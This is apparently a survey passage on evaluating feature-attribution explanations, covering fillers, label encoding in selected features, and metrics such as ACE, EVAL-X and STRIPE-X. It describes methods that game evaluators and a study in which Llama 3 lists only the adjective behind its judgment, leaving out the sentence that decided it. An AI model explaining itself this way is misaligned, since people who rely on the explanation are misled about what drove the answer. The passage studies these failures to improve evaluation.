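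Tests that keep the selected words had less room to improve, because the original model was already 85.8% confident in its label, on average, when given only those words. The wrapped model was 100% confident. When given only the remaining words, the original model was 77.7% confident and the wrapped model was 1.6% confident.

An ordinary developer would not build such a wrapper by accident, but it shows that two models can behave identically on every real review and still get very different scores. A higher score is therefore weak evidence that one model's explanations are more faithful than another's. Hsia and colleagues did not test ACE or post-hoc accuracy, but a similar wrapper could raise post-hoc accuracy to nearly 1. It could also raise ACE if it detected the explainer's selections and treated random ones differently.

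### Does ACE's random reference cancel the problem?

ACE uses the same filler whether the model sees the selected features or random ones, so the score doesn't change if the filler shifts the model's probability equally in both cases. Suppose that, if the model could ignore missing patches, it would give its label a probability of 0.7 from the selected patches and 0.5 from random ones, for an ACE of 0.2. If the filler lowers both probabilities by 0.1, ACE is still 0.2. If it lowers the first by 0.1 and the second by 0.3, ACE rises to 0.4, and the extra 0.2 comes from the filler rather than the explanation.

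The two masks have the same number of patches but often different shapes. Four patches in a square block meet the filler along eight sides, while four scattered patches meet it along 16. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* suggests that random removal can disturb a model more than orderly removal, because the pattern of holes adds misleading information. This would make the random reference too low and favour explainers that select compact regions. The opposite can also happen, and probably did when Grad-CAM got a negative ACE on the clothing images.

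Hooker and colleagues' experiment shows that a random reference can badly understate what the features contain. To compute the reference for a list of 10% of the pixels, a tester would keep a random 10%, which is the same as replacing a random 90%. In the experiment, the original network was almost always wrong when given those pixels, although a retrained one was usually right. An explainer could get a positive ACE just by selecting pixels in blocks that the original network can still process. Moving the explainer's own mask to a random position might give a fairer reference, because it keeps the mask's shape.

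If the filler dominates the model's output, the selected features and random features give much the same output, so ACE is close to zero for every explainer. A reader could then conclude that the explanations are bad when the problem is the filler.

Basu and Chakraborty came close to directly testing whether a random reference cancels the effect of the filler. They kept the 20% of words that an explainer ranked highest and compared the result with 50 random selections of the same size. The win rate is the share of random selections that the explainer's list beats, so chance is about 50%. They used two fillers for the remaining words. The first deletes them, and the second replaces them with words from other texts, excluding words that they had listed as signs of a particular label.

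If the random selections cancelled the effect of the filler, the two win rates should be similar. These are three of the results for attention weights.

| Model and task | Deletion | Words from other texts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, whether one sentence follows from another | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Qwen 2.5, same task | 77.3% | 77.5% |
| Llama 3.2, film reviews | 71.3% | 91.8% |

The first result changes from strong evidence for the explanation to slightly worse than chance. In tests of seven language models on four tasks, changing the filler moved attention's win rate across the researchers' 55% threshold for positive evidence in 5 of 28 cases. Deletion usually gave higher win rates on short texts and lower ones on long reviews, perhaps because deleting most of a long review leaves little normal text. Replacing the removed words with words from other texts keeps the length normal but may introduce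 competing evidence.

Special tokens, a third kind of filler, gave even lower win rates. In a test on 100 film-review sentences with GPT-2, an older language model, attention's win rate was 59.8% with deletion, 12.9% with a token for unknown words and 13.4% with a padding token. The low rates could come from ties rather than from random words being better, because Basu and Chakraborty count a tie as a loss. A filler that makes the model give the same output for every selection would therefore push the win rate towards zero. ACE would be zero in that case, which wouldn't suggest that the explanation was worse than random.

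The random comparison is still worth making, because it exposes scores that come only from damaging the input. In a related test on the written reasoning of language models, removing the steps that mattered most according to the explanation gave a 70-billion-parameter Llama model a high comprehensiveness score, 0.95, on one set of questions. But removing those steps beat removing random ones only 19% of the time.

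Basu and Chakraborty recommend using at least two fillers and treating any disagreement as uncertainty about the explanation. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* warns that scores from different fillers are not comparable. Agreement between fillers is reassuring only if they distort the input in different ways. Black and dark grey patches, for example, could both make a model misclassify an image as a crossword puzzle.

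## When the choice of features gives the answer away

Jethani and colleagues trained L2X on images of all ten handwritten digits and let it select only one of the 784 pixels in each image. L2X trains a selector, which picks the pixel, together with a predictor, which identifies the digit from that pixel. The predictor was correct for 96.0% of the test images, compared with 97.8% for a network that received whole images. One pixel's value can't hold that much information about a digit, so most of it came from the pixel's position. The selector receives the whole image, so it can identify the digit and then pick a pixel in a place that the predictor has learned to associate with that digit.

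An independent evaluator model, which had not learned these associations, named the correct digit from the same pixels only 11.4% of the time, about as often as if it had answered "1" for every image.

Encoding occurs when the choice of features reveals more about the label than the values of those features do. Bai and colleagues call this a combinatorial shortcut. In their example, a network highlights the first word of every positive review and the last word of every negative one, so the position of the highlighted word reveals the label regardless of what the word means.

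The 96.0% is the accuracy of L2X's own predictor, not a post-hoc accuracy. L2X learned from the true labels in this experiment, so there was no separate classifier to explain or to run on the pixels.

Jethani and colleagues tried six list lengths from 1 to 200 pixels and kept the shortest one for which the predictor's accuracy was within 5% of the whole-image network's. This rule is sensible for anyone who wants short explanations, but it favours encoding because a code needs very few features.

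### Why training produces a code

The selector and the predictor share one objective, which rewards correct predictions and limits or penalises the number of selected features. Jethani and colleagues prove that the best solution selects at most one feature if the input fully determines the label, each extra feature carries a penalty, and there are at least as many features as classes. The selector classifies the input itself and gives each class its own position, so selecting more features would increase the penalty without improving the prediction.

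When the label is uncertain, the selection can also encode a degree of confidence. There are 307,721 ways to select at most two of 784 pixels, enough to encode more than 30,000 levels of confidence for each of the ten digits.

Their other proof concerns features that determine which other features matter. Troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, is an example. For a patient with chest pain, a heart scan may be the best guide to the risk of death if troponin is abnormal, while a chest X-ray may be more useful if it is normal. A selector can pick the scan for patients with abnormal troponin and the X-ray for the rest, and the predictor can infer the troponin result from which one it receives. Selecting troponin as well would only add to the penalty, so the explanation leaves it out even though it determined which test was selected.

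These proofs describe the best possible solution, which real training may not reach. INVASE, another method that trains both networks together, reached 93.1% accuracy on the digits with its own predictor and 50.3% with the evaluator. It selected much the same pixels for every digit. BASE-X, a similar method that Jethani and colleagues built for comparison, scored 92.8% with its own predictor and 56.9% with the evaluator. It encoded some 1s and 7s by selecting few or no pixels.

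Codes can also develop without any penalty for long lists. Bai and colleagues trained a network on film reviews but let it attend only to the first five words and to four extra tokens, "A", "B", "C" and "D", added to every review. The extra tokens are always the same, so they carry no information about the film. For positive reviews, one version of the network put 68.0% of its attention on "A". For negative reviews, it put 0.1% on "A" and 93.4% on the other three. The network was using its attention weights to pass on the label, so anyone who read them as an explanation would conclude that the letter A makes a review positive.

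### Which networks can read the code

A network can learn a code only if it is trained on the selector's choices, as L2X's predictor, ROAR's retrained classifier and the approximator behind FS-A all are. These scorers can give a meaningless selection a nearly perfect score.

Post-hoc accuracy and ACE have some protection against a selector that encodes the label in its choice of features. The model being explained was never trained on the selector's masks, so it is unlikely to decode them. When Bai and colleagues gave L2X the model's label as an extra input, which makes such a code easier to form, its post-hoc accuracy on film reviews fell from 89.2% to 48.8%, about chance level. A scorer that could decode the masks would probably have given L2X a high score.

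The protection is incomplete because the mask still affects a fixed model's output. For example, black filler can make one digit look like another, and a selector could exploit this effect if its training or search used the model's output on masked inputs.

### An evaluator that trains on random selections

Jethani and colleagues designed their evaluator, EVAL-X, to avoid both codes and unfamiliar inputs. For each training example, they toss a fair coin for each feature to decide whether to replace it with a mask token, a value that never occurs in the data. The network then learns to predict the true label from the remaining features. Because the coin tosses are independent of the label, the network can't learn to infer the class from which features are masked. In theory, a perfectly trained EVAL-X returns the correct probability of each label given any subset of features.

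Jethani and colleagues tested EVAL-X on artificial data with 11 features, where they could train a separate model for each of the 2,048 possible subsets. They compared areas under the ROC curve, which give the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. EVAL-X's figures were 0.017 to 0.027 lower than the separate models' on one data set and at most 0.005 lower on another. They conclude that the trend among explainers is the same, but on the first data set L2X scored slightly higher than INVASE with EVAL-X and slightly lower with the separate models. Small differences in EVAL-X scores are therefore weak evidence that one explainer is better than another.

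Images are harder because tossing a fair coin for each pixel keeps about 392 of 784 pixels and almost never fewer than 330, so EVAL-X was not trained on images with only one pixel kept. Its accuracy of 11.4% may therefore be somewhat too low, although no fair evaluator could get near 96.0%.

The same idea can prevent encoding during training. Jethani and colleagues' own explainer, REAL-X, trains its predictor on random selections of features and trains its selector to pick a few features from which that predictor can predict well. On the digits, REAL-X's predictor scored 93.8% and EVAL-X scored 86.7% from the same pixels. This gap was far smaller than for the other methods, though REAL-X probably had some advantage in this comparison because its predictor and EVAL-X are trained in the same way.

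EVAL-X as described learns from true labels. To test an explanation of a model, it should learn from the model's labels instead.

### A definition of encoding

These examples show what encoding looks like but do not say exactly where it begins. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, define it by comparing two probabilities. An explainer encodes if, for more than a negligible share of inputs,

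P(y | x_S, and the explainer selected S) ≠ P(y | x_S)

The right-hand side is the probability of the label for everyone with these feature values. The left-hand side is the same probability for only those for whom the explainer chose to show these features. If the two differ, the explainer's choice helps to predict the label even when the values shown are already known. This can happen only if those values do not fully determine the choice.

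The definition covers three types of encoding:

- In position-based encoding, the positions stand for labels, as with L2X's single pixels. Another example is an explainer that shows a patient's height when pneumonia is likely and hair colour when a cold is likely.
- In prediction-based encoding, the explainer works out the label from the whole input and then shows whatever points to that label most strongly by itself. If a reviewer had a terrible day and thought the film was "not great", it might show "terrible", which is a stronger sign of a bad review but describes the day.
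- In marginal encoding, the explainer shows features that matter but hides the one that determined which features matter, as in the troponin example.

An explainer can't encode the answer in its choice of features if it always selects the same ones or selects them at random, independently of the input. Its explanations may be poor, but a reader can interpret the values of the selected features without considering how the features were chosen.

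### Three bits worked by hand

Puli and colleagues illustrate marginal encoding with three fair bits, a, b and c. The label y equals a 90% of the time when c is 1, and equals b 90% of the time when c is 0. The explainer shows a when c is 1 and b when c is 0, but never shows c.

Someone who knows how the explainer works can predict the label with 90% accuracy, because the explainer always shows the bit that y copies. Given only that a = 1, the probability that y is 1 is 0.7, because half of those cases have c = 1, where the probability is 0.9, and half have c = 0, where it is 0.5. Since 0.9 and 0.7 differ, the explainer encodes.

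Now suppose a fixed model has learned the rule exactly and gives its label a probability of 0.9, and the filler is zero. When c is 0, the explainer shows b and the filler for c is correct, so the model returns its original label. When c is 1, the explainer shows a, but the filler sets c to 0, so the model copies b, which is also filler, and returns 0. That matches the original label in half of these cases, so post-hoc accuracy is 0.75 overall. If the explainer also shows c, post-hoc accuracy is 1.

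The table compares this selection with three others, using a perfect EVAL-X as the evaluator. The log-probability is the average natural logarithm of the probability that EVAL-X assigns to the true label, so values closer to zero are better. ACE uses the model's own label.

| Bits shown | Evaluator's accuracy | Evaluator's log-probability | Post-hoc accuracy | ACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a if c = 1, b if c = 0 | 0.90 | −0.44 | 0.75 | 0.13 |
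| always b | 0.70 | −0.61 | 0.75 | 0.13 |
| always c | 0.50 | −0.69 | 0.50 | −0.07 |
| c, and a if c = 1, b if c = 0 | 0.90 | −0.33 | 1.00 | 0.20 |

Post-hoc accuracy and ACE do not distinguish the encoding selection from "always b", which does not encode. Leaving out c worsens both scores only because the filler gave c a false value.

The evaluator's accuracy is even less helpful, since it is 0.90 with or without c. Only the log-probability changes. The evaluator gives the shown value a probability of only 0.7, but its guess is right 90% of the time because the explainer used c to choose the bit. In simulations by Puli and colleagues, several encoding explanations also matched the best possible accuracy.

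### Which tests detect it

Puli and colleagues distinguish two standards for a test. A weak detector never gives its best possible score to an encoding explanation. A strong detector ranks every non-encoding explanation above every encoding one.

They prove that ROAR does not meet even the weaker standard. In the three-bit example, ROAR hides a when c is 1 and b when c is 0. In both cases, the remaining bits give no information about the label, so a retrained network can only guess. ROAR therefore gives the explanation the best possible score, even though it omits c. The proof also covers FRESH, which they describe as deleting the selected features rather than masking them as ROAR does.

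EVAL-X with log-probabilities is a weak detector. It reaches its best possible score (−0.33 in the table) only if the values shown support the same prediction as the whole input, in which case the choice of features adds nothing further. But it is not a strong detector, because it scores the encoding selection (−0.44) above "always c" (−0.69). If the explainer may show only one bit, the encoding selection gets the highest EVAL-X score available.

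Their own test, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty from the EVAL-X score:

STRIPE-X = EVAL-X − α × (information that the choice of features adds about the label)

The information is zero if and only if the explanation does not encode. In the three-bit example it is 0.10 nats. With α = 20, which Puli and colleagues use throughout, the encoding selection's score falls from −0.44 to −2.48, and the other scores don't change. A score below what guessing from label frequencies would give (−0.69 for two equally common labels) is a warning of encoding, because an explanation that doesn't encode can't score that low.

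A large enough α provably makes STRIPE-X a strong detector. How large it must be depends on how much the explainer encodes, and here any α above about 2.5 would be enough. In practice, trained networks must estimate both parts of the score. A large α magnifies their errors and can lead to rejecting an explanation that doesn't encode, while a small α can let an encoding explanation pass.

Puli and colleagues also tested the methods on images with two coloured patches on the left and two animals, each a cat or a dog, on the right. The label is the upper animal if the colour is blue and the lower animal if it is red. Higher values are better in every column.

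| Patches shown | Encodes? | ROAR | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a colour patch and the animal that sets the label | no | 0.69 | −0.34 | −0.38 |
| always the lower animal | no | 0.59 | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| upper or lower colour patch, depending on the label | yes | 0.51 | −0.69 | −5.95 |
| the patch whose prediction best matches the whole image's | yes | 0.69 | −0.41 | −1.30 |
| only the animal that sets the label | yes | 0.69 | −0.41 | −0.87 |

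ROAR gives two of the encoding explanations the same score as the complete one. EVAL-X ranks the complete explanation first but ranks those two above "always the lower animal". STRIPE-X scores all three encoding explanations below −0.69.

Whether that last ranking is desirable depends on what the reader wants. "Always the lower animal" shows an irrelevant picture half the time, while the explanation in the last row always shows the animal that set the label. That explanation seems more useful to someone asking about a single decision, provided they know that something else determined which animal set the label. STRIPE-X measures whether the values can be taken at face value, but a high score doesn't mean the model used the features shown.

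REAL-X can encode too. When Puli and colleagues limited it to one patch, it selected the animal that set the label and left out the colour on every image. Training on random selections prevents position codes, but it doesn't make a selector use its only choice on a colour that is uninformative by itself.

### Encoding in a language model's explanations

The definition also applies when a language model names the words behind its own answer. Puli and colleagues generated 10,000 short reviews that describe a day with one adjective and a film with another. Some end with "that is it", and others by telling the reader to reverse the adjectives. The language model Llama 3 had to judge each review's opinion of the film and list the words that led to its answer.

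For a review in which "resplendent" described the day and "hollow" described the film, Llama 3's explanation listed only "hollow". When a different ending reversed the adjectives, it listed only "resplendent". On more than 70% of the data, Llama 3 produced a marginal encoding by naming the adjective that applied to the film but not the sentence that determined which adjective applied. The STRIPE-X score was −2.78, far below the −0.69 threshold, but the EVAL-X score of about −0.50 would not have revealed the problem.

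The prompt told the model to include every word it had looked at, but also to select as few words as possible. The second instruction may have encouraged the omission, so the result does not show how often language models encode under clearer instructions. The score is also an estimate made with fine-tuned copies of GPT-2, although the omission is clear from the lists without it.

### Choosing words that satisfy the evaluator

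Hsia and colleagues showed that someone who knows how EVAL-X works can get good scores with encoding. They used two methods on film reviews, neither of which uses information about how the model reached its label.

One method counts how often each word appears in positive and negative training reviews. For a new review, it takes the model's label and selects the words most typical of that label. With ten words, EVAL-X was right on 83.7% of reviews, compared with 92.5% for a classifier that decodes the label from the selection. Hsia and colleagues treat a drop of more than ten points as a sign of encoding, so the ten-word explanations pass. EVAL-X scored 61.5% with one word and 92.4% with 100 words.

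The other method queries the evaluator, EVAL-X, and selects any single word for which it returns the classifier's label, so EVAL-X's accuracy equals the classifier's. A variant without access to EVAL-X trains four imitations of it and selects the word by their vote. Given only that word, EVAL-X was right on 84.0% of reviews.

Puli and colleagues respond that EVAL-X weakly detects encoding, meaning that an explanation with the highest possible EVAL-X score doesn't encode. That is correct for log-probabilities, but Hsia and colleagues gamed accuracy and the area under the ROC curve, the measures that Jethani and colleagues reported. The three-bit example shows that an explanation that encodes can reach the best possible accuracy.

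The guarantee also assumes a perfect evaluator and no limit on the number of features. Puli and colleagues describe an evaluator that wrongly treats one noise feature as proof of a positive label and another as proof of a negative one. An explainer that shows the matching noise feature for each label would get a perfect score. Querying a trained evaluator for words that produce the right answer is an efficient way to find such errors.

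The same trick works on post-hoc accuracy, with the model being explained in place of the evaluator. Suppose all three bits in the earlier example are 1. The model copies a and returns 1, but if the explainer shows only a, the filler makes the model return 0. If the explainer shows b instead, which the model ignored, the model returns 1 and the labels match. An explainer that searches for a matching bit on every input raises post-hoc accuracy from 0.75 to 0.875 and ACE from 0.13 to 0.23. ACE's comparison with random selections doesn't prevent this, because the search doesn't raise the random selections' score.

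### When the explainer knows the label

Many explainers compute scores for one class at a time, so the user has to specify a class. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, show that this can leak information about the class. In their example, a patient has a 55% chance of returning to hospital, given a discharge summary that includes the words "denies chest pain". An explainer that looks for evidence of readmission may leave out "denies", and the remaining words could make the chance look like 80%.

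If the user specifies the true label to the explainer, the selected features can predict that label better on average than the whole input does. This is called label leakage, and it signals a problem because part of an input can't contain more information than all of it. An explainer that receives only the input can't produce this average improvement.

*Don't be fooled* tests seven explainers of this kind, including LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM, on heart recordings, photographs of retinas and discharge summaries. The evaluator was a network trained on random selections of features. When the explainers had the true label, the evaluator predicted it better from the features many of them selected than from the whole input, on all three data sets. An imperfect evaluator could produce the same pattern, so the researchers compared these explainers with two that can't leak the label. The features those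 two selected gave better predictions than the whole input only in some cases, and only slightly, which suggests that leakage caused most of the improvement seen with the other explainers.

Using the model's predicted label removes this average advantage, but the explanation can still make individual predictions look too certain. If a model gives a patient a 52% chance of dying, an explainer that highlights evidence for death may hide nearly all the evidence for survival.

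A one-sided selection of features gets a higher ACE than a balanced one. Suppose random features give the predicted label a probability of 0.50. A balanced selection that reproduces the model's probability of 0.52 has an individual effect of 0.02, while a one-sided selection that gives 0.95 has an effect of 0.45. Post-hoc accuracy counts both as matches. A high ACE therefore shows that the selected features raise the probability of the predicted label, but they may misrepresent the model's confidence in it.

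The paper recommends explainers designed to preserve all of the model's probabilities. In its tests with predicted labels, these explainers scored best on the heart recordings and retinas, but LIME and a version of SHAP scored best on the discharge summaries. Several differences were tiny. Users may also want a one-sided explanation. For example, a chemist looking for an antibiotic may only need to know which parts of a molecule make it more likely to stop bacteria.

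### Training selectors not to encode

Liang and colleagues added to their selector a second approximator that predicts the model's label from the unselected features. The selector earns a reward when the first approximator succeeds and a penalty when the second one does. Both approximators' inputs show which features are missing, so encoding the label in the positions of the selected features helps both equally. The selector therefore gains nothing from this encoding if the reward and penalty have equal weight.

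This raised post-hoc accuracy on film reviews and also led the selector to words that the model relied on more. Without the second approximator, removing the selected words left the model's label unchanged on 97.62% of reviews, so the model had hardly relied on them. With it, the figure was 59.05%. On the handwritten digits, Liang and colleagues gave the penalty a weight of only 0.001, so it can't have done much to stop the selector from using a code there.

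Bai and colleagues tried two other remedies. The first trains L2X's predictor on random masks, freezes it and then trains the selector, much as REAL-X does. The second keeps the selector's masks but reweights the training examples by P(y)/P(y|mask), so that the mask alone no longer predicts the label. If half of all reviews are positive but 90% of those with a certain mask are positive, each positive review with that mask gets a weight of 0.56 and each negative one a weight of 5.

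The table gives post-hoc accuracy. The last three rows are for versions of L2X that also receive the model's label.

| Version of L2X | Film reviews | Yelp reviews | 3s and 8s | Pullovers and shirts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 89.2% | 88.2% | 91.4% | 77.3% |
| With the model's label | 48.8% | 77.8% | 94.9% | 85.3% |
| With random masks first | 97.1% | 99.0% | 66.3% | 89.4% |
| With reweighting | 94.3% | 87.7% | 99.8% | 95.4% |

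Random masks work better for text, and reweighting works better for images. Bai and colleagues suggest this is because a few random words often reveal the tone of a review, while a few random pixels rarely reveal what is in a picture, so a predictor learns little from those pixels.

Some encoding may remain despite these scores. A selector that knows the model's label can pick words that on their own indicate that label, which raises post-hoc accuracy. When Liang and colleagues withheld the label from their selector, its score fell from 98.48% to 92.47%. The difference may come partly from better explanations and partly from prediction-based encoding.

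Neither Liang and colleagues' penalty nor the reweighting would prevent the marginal encoding in the three-bit example. The mask there reveals only c, and c alone gives no information about the label, so every training example keeps a weight of 1. The unselected bits give no information about the label either, so the second approximator can do no better than chance and the selector receives no penalty. Training on random masks does not help if the explainer may show only one bit. If it may show two, the best selection for a predictor trained on random masks is c and the bit that c points to.

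## Tests where the features the model uses are known

A selector trained on nearly the same quantity as a metric will score well on that metric even if the metric is poor. L2X's objective is close to post-hoc accuracy, so its high post-hoc accuracy shows mainly that its training worked. We can test whether a high score means that an explainer found the features the model uses only if we know those features in advance.

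### Searching for the highest score

Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, ask why anyone who trusts a metric would use an explainer such as LIME when a program can search for the explanation with the best score. Their program looks for the ranking of words that maximizes comprehensiveness minus sufficiency, each averaged over all list lengths. A 19-word sentence has about 10^17 possible rankings, too many to try, so the program builds rankings one word at a time and keeps at most the 100 best partial rankings at each step.

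On sentences from film reviews, the search beat every explainer on the target score. It took 4.37 seconds, compared with 4.75 for LIME. A version that kept only the best start took 0.38 seconds and still beat LIME.

The list of k words that maximises ACE is even easier to find. The random reference is the same for every explainer, so the best list is the one that gives the model's label the highest probability. For k = 1 and a review of 231 words, 231 runs of the model are enough to find it. With two classes, that list also preserves the label if any list of the same length does, so one search finds a list that maximises both ACE and post-hoc accuracy.

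An explanation found this way could score well only because of quirks in the metric, so Zhou and Shah also scored it on four metrics that the search had not used. The table shows two of these metrics and two tests with known answers. Occlusion scores each word by how much the output changes when that word alone is removed.

| Explainer | Target score | Label changes when the top word is removed | Words removed before the label changes | Planted words found, both classes | Planted words found, one class |
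|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct search | 0.720 | 25.0% | 25.2% | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| LIME | 0.649 | 25.5% | 28.1% | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| SHAP | 0.578 | 23.0% | 36.1% | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| Occlusion | 0.469 | 26.4% | 40.6% | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Gradients | 0.218 | 10.5% | 54.5% | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Random | 0.006 | 3.4% | 72.3% | 0.25 | 0.24 |

The direct search needed to remove the fewest words to change the label, and it came close to the best score on the effect of removing the top word. Occlusion necessarily scores best on that second metric, because it ranks words by the same change that the metric measures. On a third metric, the correlation between a word's score and the effect of deleting it, the search scored 0.438 and LIME 0.527. The fourth metric ranked random explanations first, which Zhou and Shah attribute to a flaw in the metric. They recommend the search. However, all these metrics change the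 words and observe the same model's output, so agreement among them is only weak evidence that the explanation is right.

The last two columns are a more independent check. Zhou and Shah gave the training sentences random labels and then inserted a sentence of praise or criticism to match each label, so an accurate model had to use the inserted words. When both classes had insertions, the direct search found fewer of these words than plain gradients did, although it scored more than three times as high on the metric it optimizes. When only positive inputs had insertions, the search did best. In that case, removing the insertion produces a typical negative input, which is the kind of change that raises the comprehensiveness score.

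Zhou and Shah point out that an explainer can't search for the explanation that scores best on a test with planted features, because it doesn't have the list of planted features.

### Data made from a known rule

Jethani and colleagues used three artificial data sets, S1 to S3, in which each input has 11 independent random numbers, x_1 to x_11. The last number decides which formula sets the label. In S1,

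P(y = 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(x_1 x_2)) if x_11 < 0

P(y = 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(x_3² + x_4² + x_5² + x_6² − 4)) otherwise

A correct explanation therefore lists x_11 with either two or four other features. S2 replaces the second formula with one that uses x_7 to x_10, and S3 switches between that formula and the one that uses x_3 to x_6. The table gives the results for S1.

| Explainer | Accuracy of its own predictor | True features found | Selected features that are irrelevant | x_11 found | EVAL-X accuracy |
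|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INVASE | 71.3% | 80.6% | 1.3% | 41.1% | 66.8% |
| BASE-X | 71.0% | 84.7% | 1.3% | 35.0% | 68.5% |
| REAL-X | 70.1% | 98.4% | 10.7% | 100.0% | 68.6% |
| L2X | 67.1% | 78.5% | 22.0% | 24.3% | 68.4% |

INVASE has higher accuracy than REAL-X, although INVASE missed the deciding feature on most inputs and REAL-X never did. Each method's accuracy is measured with its own predictor, and INVASE's predictor can infer the sign of x_11 from which features were selected, as in the troponin example. Jethani and colleagues also chose each method's settings for the highest accuracy, so a setting that left out x_11 could be chosen.

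Despite REAL-X's advantage, about one in ten of the features it selected were irrelevant. The right number of features was three or five, so L2X, which always selected four, could not be completely right on any input. EVAL-X, the evaluator trained on random selections, ranks REAL-X first, but only 0.1 percentage points above BASE-X, which found x_11 about a third of the time.

These results do not show how post-hoc accuracy would rank the methods, because there was no separate model to explain. As in the three-bit example, leaving out just x_11 would lower post-hoc accuracy only when the filler switched the model to the wrong formula.

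### Planted watermarks and words

Tests on real photographs and texts need a planted feature that the model must use to be accurate. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) paired similar species of birds and assigned the labels at random, so nothing in the original photographs could predict the labels. They then altered the positive images, for example by adding a watermark or blurring one area. Of the 100 networks they trained, 70 reached more than 95% accuracy, which required using the alteration.

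An ideal heat map would give nearly all its score to the altered region, but none of the five explainers did this consistently. SHAP was best. On average, it put 69% of its score inside regions that covered 40% of the image, compared with 40% for a random map. The explainers often detected a watermark better than its absence, although its absence is a good reason for a negative label. The correct list for an image without a watermark would contain an ordinary piece of background, which a user would probably dismiss as a mistake.

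Zhou and colleagues randomly labeled beer reviews as positive or negative, then changed every article to "the" in the positive reviews and to "a" in the negative ones. A network with attention was more than 97% accurate but put only 8.6% of its attention on articles, which made up 7.9% of the words.

They also tested networks that first select words, then classify the review from those words alone. These were all more than 97% accurate too, including one that mostly selected the first few words of each review along with some of the articles. A single article is enough to determine the label, so accuracy from the selected words, like post-hoc accuracy, can't distinguish a complete list from one that is mostly irrelevant. In a second version, only the articles in one half of each review matched the label. The networks still selected some articles from the other half, which could mislead a reader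 more than unrelated words would.

Randomising the labels matters because a model may not use a planted feature, even one that predicts the label perfectly. Yang (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, trained models on data designed to make some features more important than others. Zhou and colleagues object that if the background also predicts the label perfectly, a model can ignore the planted object. They found a similar problem in a data set of dogs and birds with matching backgrounds, where a trained model was highly accurate when shown only the animal or only the background. An explainer that highlighted the animal would have failed the test, even though it might have been correct.

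More recent tests use other kinds of known features. *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2024) uses backdoors, which are triggers planted during training that make a model return a chosen label. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) constructs correct explanations for simple images, time series and tables by intervening on the inputs.

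### Knowing the data is not knowing the network

A network can score perfectly on artificial data without learning the intended rule. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on images whose labels depended on objects both in the centre and at the edge. It reached 100% accuracy on the training images but used only the objects at the edge. A test based on the intended rule would have penalised an explainer for correctly leaving out the central objects.

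Zhang and colleagues set a network's weights by hand. Their main example has 17 layers and 675,033 parameters. It counts the pixels of each colour, ignoring the background, and returns the most common colour, so the relevant pixels are known exactly. They also built a version that responds unpredictably to colours outside the data set, as trained networks often do with unfamiliar inputs.

Because the relevant pixels were known, the researchers could test metrics as well as explainers. They ranked the explainers by how well each explainer's maps matched those pixels, then correlated that ranking with the rankings from three metrics. A correlation of 1 would mean that two rankings had the same order. Sensitivity-N, the third metric, checks whether the scores of a group of pixels add up to the change in output when the group is removed.

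| Network's response to unfamiliar colours | Insertion | Deletion | Sensitivity-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| None | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.81 |

The insertion result is the most relevant to ACE because, with the same filler, an ACE averaged over list lengths would rank the explainers in the same order. It would therefore also have a correlation of 0.02 with the true ranking when the network responds unpredictably. This network's connections are random, so the result may exaggerate the problem in trained networks. Even a good metric might not reach a correlation of 1, because the true ranking also depends on the sizes of the scores, while insertion uses only their order.

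Explainers that need a filler failed for a similar reason. Integrated gradients passed the test when its filler was the true background, a dark grey with a value of 20 in each colour channel, but failed with the usual black. Nobody knows the right filler for a real photograph.

Carmichael and Scheirer (2021), in *A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers*, also take the correct explanation from the model instead of the data. Their models add up separate terms, each a function of a few features, so the contribution of every term is known. They found that an explanation can reproduce the model's output accurately but divide it wrongly among the features. For example, if two features contribute +2 and −1, an explanation that gives each +0.5 still adds up to the correct total. SHAP did best, but all the explainers got worse with more features and more complex interactions.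 The method is of little use for a network in which every feature interacts with every other, because there are no separate terms to compare.

A planted feature can also test for false positives. In *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?*, Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025) add a feature that tracks the model's output only after training, so the model can't have learned to rely on it. In images, the feature is a bright pixel in the top-left corner, and several explainers shifted some of their score to it. Tan and colleagues count this shift as an error by the explainers. Their reading is convincing for tabular data, where the added feature was random noise during training and the model had reason to ignore it. It is less certain for images, because a network that never saw a bright pixel in that corner during training might still respond to one.

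### Whether metrics agree

When the features a model uses are unknown, researchers can still check whether metrics are consistent. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, tested four explainers and an edge detector on 10,000 small photographs in ten classes. For each image, they ranked the five by how fast the model's confidence fell as they removed up to 100 of the 1,024 pixels. They measured how well the rankings agreed across images on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The highest value for any metric was 0.48, or 0.37 without the edge detector. Researchers often consider values below 0.65 unreliable.

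Low agreement across images does not prove that the metric is wrong, since different explainers may be best for different images. The average scores were precise because there were so many images, but a user could not rely on them to choose an explainer for one new image.

The order of removal had a more worrying effect. When Tomsett and colleagues removed the most important pixels first, gradients multiplied by the input did best with one filler and SHAP with another. When they removed the least important pixels first, which resembles keeping a very long list, the edge detector was among the best and gradients multiplied by the input came last. The edge detector doesn't use the model. It probably did well because it gives low scores to large areas of a single colour, which the model can lose without much effect. Tomsett and colleagues studied only one network and one collection of images,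 and they present the results as showing that metrics can be unreliable, not that they always are.

Consistency is not enough either. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024), which adapts two of these checks, notes that a reliable test need not be valid. For example, a metric that ranked explainers alphabetically would give the same ranking on every image without measuring whether their explanations find the features the model uses.

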